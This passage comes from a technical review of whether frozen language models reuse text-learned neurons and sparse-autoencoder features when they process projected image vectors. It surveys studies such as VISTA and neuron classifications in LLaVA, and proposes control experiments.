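The two accounts make different predictions, although most of the tests have complications:

| Experiment | If the neurons already responded to horses | If the projection recruited them |
|---|---|---|
| Run GPT-J on people's captions for the same pictures | They fire more on captions about horses than on others | They may show no such preference |
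| Train projections from other seeds and encoders | Mostly the same neurons fire on horses | Different neurons may fire on horses |
| Replace GPT-J's layers with random ones | Few neurons respond to horses and support the word | Similar neurons appear anyway |
| Train on captions with scrambled nouns | The projection learns the new pairings less well | It learns them about as well |

The most direct test is to measure the same neurons' activations on captions. COCO has several human captions for each photograph, so researchers could compare a neuron's highest activation on the patches with its highest activation on the caption, over thousands of photographs. Shuffling the captions would give a baseline. The text should also include passages that lead up to "horse" without containing it, and passages that use the word without referring to the animal, such as the Trojan example, to distinguish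 a response to the animal from a response to the word.

A positive result for one neuron would show that it already responded to horses, but not that pictures activate it in the same way as text. Any vector with a large enough component along the neuron's input weights will make it fire. The whole set of neurons active at a patch would be more informative. If a picture of a horse activated unit 2019 but few of the other neurons that text about horses activates, the projection would be activating an existing horse neuron in a different way than text does. The overlaps that Fu and colleagues measured don't settle this, because they compare rankings rather than activations.

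The test with several projections could use those of Merullo and colleagues, who connected CLIP, NF-ResNet50 and BEIT to the same GPT-J. Researchers could select the top 100 neurons for pictures of horses with each encoder and count how many recur across encoders. Two random sets of 100 neurons from layers 5 to 10 would share about 0.1 neurons on average. Finding different neurons each time would be good evidence of recruitment, but finding the same ones would be less decisive, because some neurons may be easier to recruit from any starting point. Krojer and colleagues varied the encoder and the seed, but compared the nearest words rather than the neurons.

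Testing a model with random layers in place of GPT-J's would complement LiMBeR's tests with random image encoders. Random layers can't generate sentences, so the projection would have to be trained on a single noun per picture, with GPT-J's own embedding and unembedding kept in place. If neurons in the random layers matched the outlines of horses as closely as GPT-J's do, the overlap scores in the 2023 paper would mostly reflect BEIT's features. The word lists would still need another explanation, since random output weights don't produce coherent lists.

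Scrambling the nouns in the training captions would test whether the projection depends on how concepts are arranged in GPT-J. For example, every "horse" could become "teapot" and every "zebra" could become "ladder", so a linear map would have to send similar animals to unrelated words. Phrases such as "a man riding a teapot" are unlikely in English and would slow training even if the arrangement of concepts didn't matter, so a fair comparison would again use one noun per picture. If the projection learned the scrambled nouns as quickly and accurately as the real ones, good captions from a linear map would be poor evidence that GPT-J and BEIT organise concepts in a similar way.

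## Whether the same units respond to text and to projected images

Schwettmann and colleagues did not test GPT-J's neurons on text, so the closest evidence comes from other models. Venhoff and colleagues used their linear projection from CLIP to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it to test whether image vectors activate features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from Gemma's activations on text.

### A dictionary learned from text

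For a residual-stream vector x, a basic sparse autoencoder computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each number in f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ close to x while keeping the total of f small, so that a few features account for each vector. The dictionaries for Gemma, called Gemma Scope, cover every layer. A language model wrote a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it.

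The feature dictionary is a better test of what existed before the projection than a neuron's list of promoted words, because a feature's description comes from the inputs that make it fire. If a feature that fires on text about horses also fires on pictures of horses, the model's representations of the two share a part that existed before the model received any images.

A feature, unlike a neuron, is a direction in the residual stream that a separate network has identified, and many neurons can write to it. Suppose neuron A writes the vector (1, 0) for text about horses, and neuron B writes the same vector for pictures of horses. A horse feature along (1, 0) will fire in both cases, even though neither neuron does. Neurons in later layers that read this direction will tend to respond to both text and pictures. Shared features at one layer are therefore better evidence about neurons in later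 layers than about those in earlier ones.

The Gemma Scope dictionaries are also slightly mismatched to the model, because they were trained on the original Gemma-2-2b and the experiment used the instruction-tuned version. Venhoff and colleagues ran text through the same model and dictionaries for comparison, which should reveal any large error from the mismatch.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and matching descriptions

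The first measure is the reconstruction error, averaged over the N image positions at layer ℓ:

E(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ ‖x_i − x̂_i‖²

A low error means features learned from text can account for the image vectors. A dictionary could also reach a low error by using many irrelevant features, so the researchers measured the fraction of its features that are active. They call this fraction "sparsity", although a lower value means a sparser representation. If image vectors resemble text vectors, both the error and this fraction should be close to their values on text.

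Neither measure shows whether the active features fit the picture. To test this, the researchers discarded features that fired on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used for the descriptions. They took the three strongest remaining features across all image positions and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

Venhoff and colleagues used 5,000 examples for the first two measures and 1,000 for the descriptions. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that the image vectors are "fully mapped" onto the language model's features by that layer but misaligned in earlier layers.

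"Fully" is too strong, because one matching description out of three counts as a success. A useful baseline would pair each image's features with a different image, since a description such as "people outdoors" fits many photographs. The model was also fairly weak. It answered 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a test about the contents of photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was trained on images as well as text.

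If the same pattern held in GPT-J, image vectors would start to resemble text at around layer 19 of 28. Almost all of GPT-J's published top-scoring neurons are in earlier layers, as is the main horse neuron, so they would be firing on vectors that do not resemble text overall. This would be consistent with the projection recruiting these neurons but would not establish it, because a vector could have the usual component for horses along a neuron's input weights even if the rest of it were unlike text.

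### The convergence does not occur in every model

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated these measurements with frozen, instruction-tuned versions of the language models Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They connected each model to CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA through a linear projection. Like DINOv2, I-JEPA learned from images alone.

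Both Gemma models showed the late convergence, though with DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma it came only near the end of the network. LLaMA didn't show it. At every layer, the image vectors in LLaMA activated too many features and had a high reconstruction error, and the rate of matching descriptions was low.

The LLaMA model could still use the images. With DINOv2, it answered 41.0% of the GQA questions correctly, compared with 43.5% for the smaller Gemma. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, both scored 76.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. A frozen language model can therefore get useful information from image vectors that never resemble text when analyzed with a sparse autoencoder. The late convergence in Gemma may not be what enables it to caption images.

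### Why a text dictionary might fail on meaningful vectors

These results seem to conflict with those of Krojer and colleagues, who found that image vectors already resemble words that fit the image at the input. Both results could hold if the vectors arrive in a format that text reaches only in the middle layers. A dictionary trained only on layer 1 representations of text would then fail on these vectors even if they were meaningful. None of these papers tested this interpretation.

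Format alone doesn't quite explain where the dictionaries start to work. Krojer and colleagues often found the closest match in layers 8 to 16 of models with around 30 layers, which corresponds roughly to layers 7 to 14 of the smaller Gemma. If the format were the only problem, the dictionaries should start to work in those layers, but they start at layer 18. LLaMA is a bigger problem for this explanation. Krojer and colleagues found readable image vectors in LLaMA3-8B, but the dictionaries for the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B fail at every layer.

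The length of the vectors could explain more. LatentLens ignores length because it uses cosine similarity, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't. Suppose a feature counts as active only above a threshold of 2, and a patch vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the horse feature and 0.05 with each of many unrelated features. Suppose also that the reconstruction always misses a tenth of the vector's length:

| Length of the vector | Horse feature | Each unrelated feature | Features above the threshold | Squared error |
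|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.5 | Horse only | 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 5 | All of them | 100 |

The longer vector points in the same direction but looks dense and is badly reconstructed. If image vectors start out much longer than text vectors, as they often did in the LatentLens models, the difference in length could shrink with depth, because text vectors usually grow as the layers add to them. This could make the two converge in later layers without any change in meaning.

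The length of the image vectors doesn't explain the low rate of matching descriptions, though. In the example, "horse" remains the strongest feature at any length. A large component shared by all image vectors could explain the low rate, because it could make the same irrelevant features the strongest for every picture. Venhoff and colleagues' filter for frequent features would remove some of these, but not those just below its limits.

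Researchers could test these explanations with existing models and dictionaries. They could apply a middle-layer dictionary to the input vectors, rescale the vectors to the usual length of text vectors, or subtract the average image vector from them. If one of these changes made the right features appear in the early layers, the late convergence would be due more to the dictionaries than to when Gemma recognises what is in the picture.

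### Training the projection to use text features

Kravets and colleagues also tried to remove the mismatch during training. Their method, VISTA, adds the reconstruction error of the text dictionaries to the usual captioning error:

L = L_caption + L_SAE

L_SAE is the error at the image positions, averaged over the chosen layers, which were the first five in the main experiments. The language model and its dictionaries stay fixed, so only changes to the projection can lower either error.

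Image vectors now matched text in reconstruction error and sparsity from the first layer, including in LLaMA. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma, the average rate of matching descriptions roughly tripled, to 0.63. The rate was 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training photographs.

The better reconstruction is expected because the training optimised for it. The matching descriptions are more informative, since L_SAE doesn't specify which features should go with which picture. A patch showing a cat could have a low reconstruction error while activating features for cars. Only the captioning error favours the cat features, because it is lower when the vectors lead the frozen model to write "cat". The matches suggest that pictures can be brought into the model through features it learned from text.

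The researchers then tested whether these features affect the output. They chose the patches covering an object in each of 100 COCO photographs, and at those patches subtracted the direction of its feature or added the direction of another. In one example, adding "dog" at the patches showing a cat changed the description to "a dog sitting on a couch with a pillow". Another language model scored each result: 0 if the change failed, 1 if it worked but the description gained details that weren't in the picture, and 2 if it worked cleanly. These are the results with DINOv2, before and after adding L_SAE to the training:

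| Language model | GQA (%) | POPE (%) | Removing an object (0–2) | Replacing an object (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.5 → 42.1 | 76.6 → 76.3 | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.8 → 83.2 | 0.22 → 1.46 | 0.04 → 1.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.0 → 51.6 | 76.6 → 84.2 | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 |

Replacement shows that a direction learned from text can produce the word "dog" at an image position. The layers that turn this direction into the word learned to do so without images, so this is causal evidence that the frozen model uses some of the same machinery for text and images. It doesn't show that the model was already using the "cat" direction to represent the picture of the cat, because a strong enough "dog" signal might override any other representation. Removing the "cat" direction is a better test, but subtracting a large vector could also damage the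 patch's representation, so subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length would be a useful control.

The near-zero scores without L_SAE may not mean that an ordinary projection uses no text features. Kravets and colleagues used the same procedure for both kinds of projection, with a fixed strength of 10. If the ordinary image vectors are much longer, a change of that size would barely affect them. Scaling the change to the length of each vector would make the comparison fairer.

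LLaMA's improvement on GQA shows that ordinary training failed to find a better solution that was available to it, since both projections are linear and feed the same frozen model. The extra term may have helped by keeping the vectors close to features the model could already use, or just by controlling their length.

VISTA also shows that the encoder strongly affects where a feature fires. For features that corresponded to an object in the picture, the researchers checked whether the patch with the highest activation lay inside a human-drawn box around the object. With the smaller Gemma, it did in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA and 20.1% for CLIP. With the larger Gemma and CLIP, the figure was 64.2%. So a unit that fires outside the object's outline may still represent the object, and good overlap partly reflects how well the encoder keeps information in place.

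*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a new sparse encoder on the activations of two frozen models, DINOv2 and the text-only Vicuna-7B. The training rewards each sparse unit for responding the same way to an image and its caption. Any shared units in this encoder therefore result from that training and aren't evidence of what Vicuna contained beforehand.

A more relevant baseline kept both models frozen and used an ordinary linear projection, which reached a CIDEr of 28.6 on COCO, in the units used for LiMBeR. A mapping restricted to a rotation, estimated by aligning visual vectors with text vectors, reached 35.5. A linear projection could represent the same rotation, so its lower score must come from how it was trained. As with LLaMA, ordinary caption training seems not to have found a projection that makes better use of the language model's existing arrangement of concepts.

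### Neurons that fire on both images and text

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, recorded individual neurons rather than sparse features. They ran 23,000 COCO images with detailed descriptions through LLaVA-1.5-7B and classified its 352,256 MLP neurons as follows:

1. Scale each neuron's activations from 0 to 10, where 10 is its maximum and negative values count as 0.
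2. Find the 50 image-text pairs on which the neuron fires most strongly.
3. Count a pair as visual if more than four image positions exceed 2, and as textual if more than two text tokens exceed 3. A pair that meets both conditions is multimodal, and one that meets neither is unknown.
4. Use the share of the 50 pairs in each category as the probability that the neuron belongs to it.

They repeated this with InternVL 2.5, which has 458,752 such neurons. The table shows the percentage of neurons with a probability above 80% for each type:

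| Type of neuron | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL 2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Text | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Multimodal | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Unknown | 5.7 | 12.8 |
| No type above 80% | 69.2 | 69.5 |

In LLaVA, this gives about 19,000 clearly multimodal neurons. One fired on pictures of doughnuts and on words about them, and another on aeroplanes and airports. In both models, multimodal neurons were most common in the higher layers, while visual and text neurons were mostly in the early and middle layers. This resembles Gemma's late convergence and contrasts with the many early neurons on the GPT-J shortlist.

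The classification doesn't require a neuron to respond to the same thing in text and in images. A neuron that fired on patches of sky and on the word "the" would count as multimodal. Xu and colleagues say that the text and image patches that activate a neuron usually agree in meaning, but they base this on examples. They had GPT-4o describe 800 neurons of each type and predicted each neuron's activations from its description. For multimodal neurons, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.235 with the real activations, compared with 0.175 when GPT-4o had seen randomly chosen examples instead of the strongest ones. A correlation of 0.235 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so the descriptions leave out most of what these neurons do.

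The text activations are also hard to interpret because the image was present. When LLaVA processes the word "doughnuts" in the description, attention may have already brought information about the picture to that position, so the neuron could be responding to the picture both times. Running the same descriptions without images would show whether the neuron responds to the text alone.

Above all, neither language model was frozen. Training on images changed the weights of both, which could have made text neurons respond to images or created multimodal neurons that the original models lacked. InternVL has a larger share of visual neurons and a smaller share of text neurons than LLaVA. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because InternVL's training put more emphasis on vision, but the two started from different language models, so the comparison is only weak evidence that training caused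 the difference.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found similar overlap between features in LLaVA-1.5. They compared the features active when the model defined a concept without an image ("What is a clock?") with those active when it described a picture of the same thing. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the most active features were the same. But they trained the sparse autoencoder on activations from LLaVA captioning images, so its features may not have existed in the text model. They also measured the features for pictures on the text of LLaVA's response, and a description of a clock will probably activate clock features whether or not the image patches do. Olson and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and preliminary.

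*Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) provides the broadest evidence for frozen language models, covering models of up to seven billion parameters. Image and text tokens occupy different regions of the representation space, but they use overlapping weights and move closer together inside the model. The weights were fixed, so training on images cannot have created the overlap.

Overlap between the weights used for text and images is much weaker evidence of shared concepts than a neuron that responds to horses in both. Every token passes through the same layers, and some weights may matter for almost any input. Shukor and Cord attribute the alignment between image and text vectors mostly to the architecture. If so, the vectors could become more similar without representing the same concepts, for instance because each layer adds a similar vector to both. If a text vector is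 (0, 1) and an image vector is (10, 0), their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (20, 20) to both raises it to about 0.98, even though the added vector doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Comparing pictures of horses with text about horses and with text about boats would show whether the alignment depends on content.

### What training on images adds to a language model

Comparing a vision-language model with the text-only model it came from can show whether training created a shared structure or built on one that was already there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, made comparisons of this kind for directions in the stream. They computed the average vectors for text and for images, and took the normalised difference between them, v. Then they removed this direction while the model worked on text alone:

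h ← h − (h · v) v

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction from the first eight layers lowered accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on a task about following directions, but largely preserved accuracy on a logic task. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar architecture, lowered accuracy on the direction-following task by only 2.0 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training introduced the structure in Chameleon.

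This comparison is weaker than it looks because Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch on text and images together, rather than starting from LLaMA-7B. There is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to use the same direction for the same purpose. LLaMA could have an equivalent structure along a different direction, which the test would miss.

The Qwen models make a better comparison because Qwen2.5-VL was built from the Qwen2.5 language model. Removing the Qwen2.5-VL direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on the logic tasks used as a control. The text-only model therefore already relied on this direction for spatial reasoning. In a similar comparison for Qwen3, the difference was about 34 points in the text model and 30 in the vision-language model, but the removal also lowered the text model's accuracy by about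 5 points on every task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training strengthened the structure and made it more specific. The Qwen3 result is less clear evidence that text alone produced the structure, because the developers have not fully disclosed the language model's training data.

The Qwen result shows that a structure found in a vision-language model can predate the model's training on images, even when that training also changed the language model. The result concerns spatial reasoning and directions rather than objects and neurons, but the multimodal neurons in LLaVA could also predate training on images. LLaVA-1.5's language model started out as Vicuna, so researchers could test this by running text about doughnuts through Vicuna and recording the neuron in the same position as LLaVA's doughnut neuron. If it already fired on that text, training on images may only have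 connected it to pictures. If it didn't, the training probably changed what the neuron responds to.
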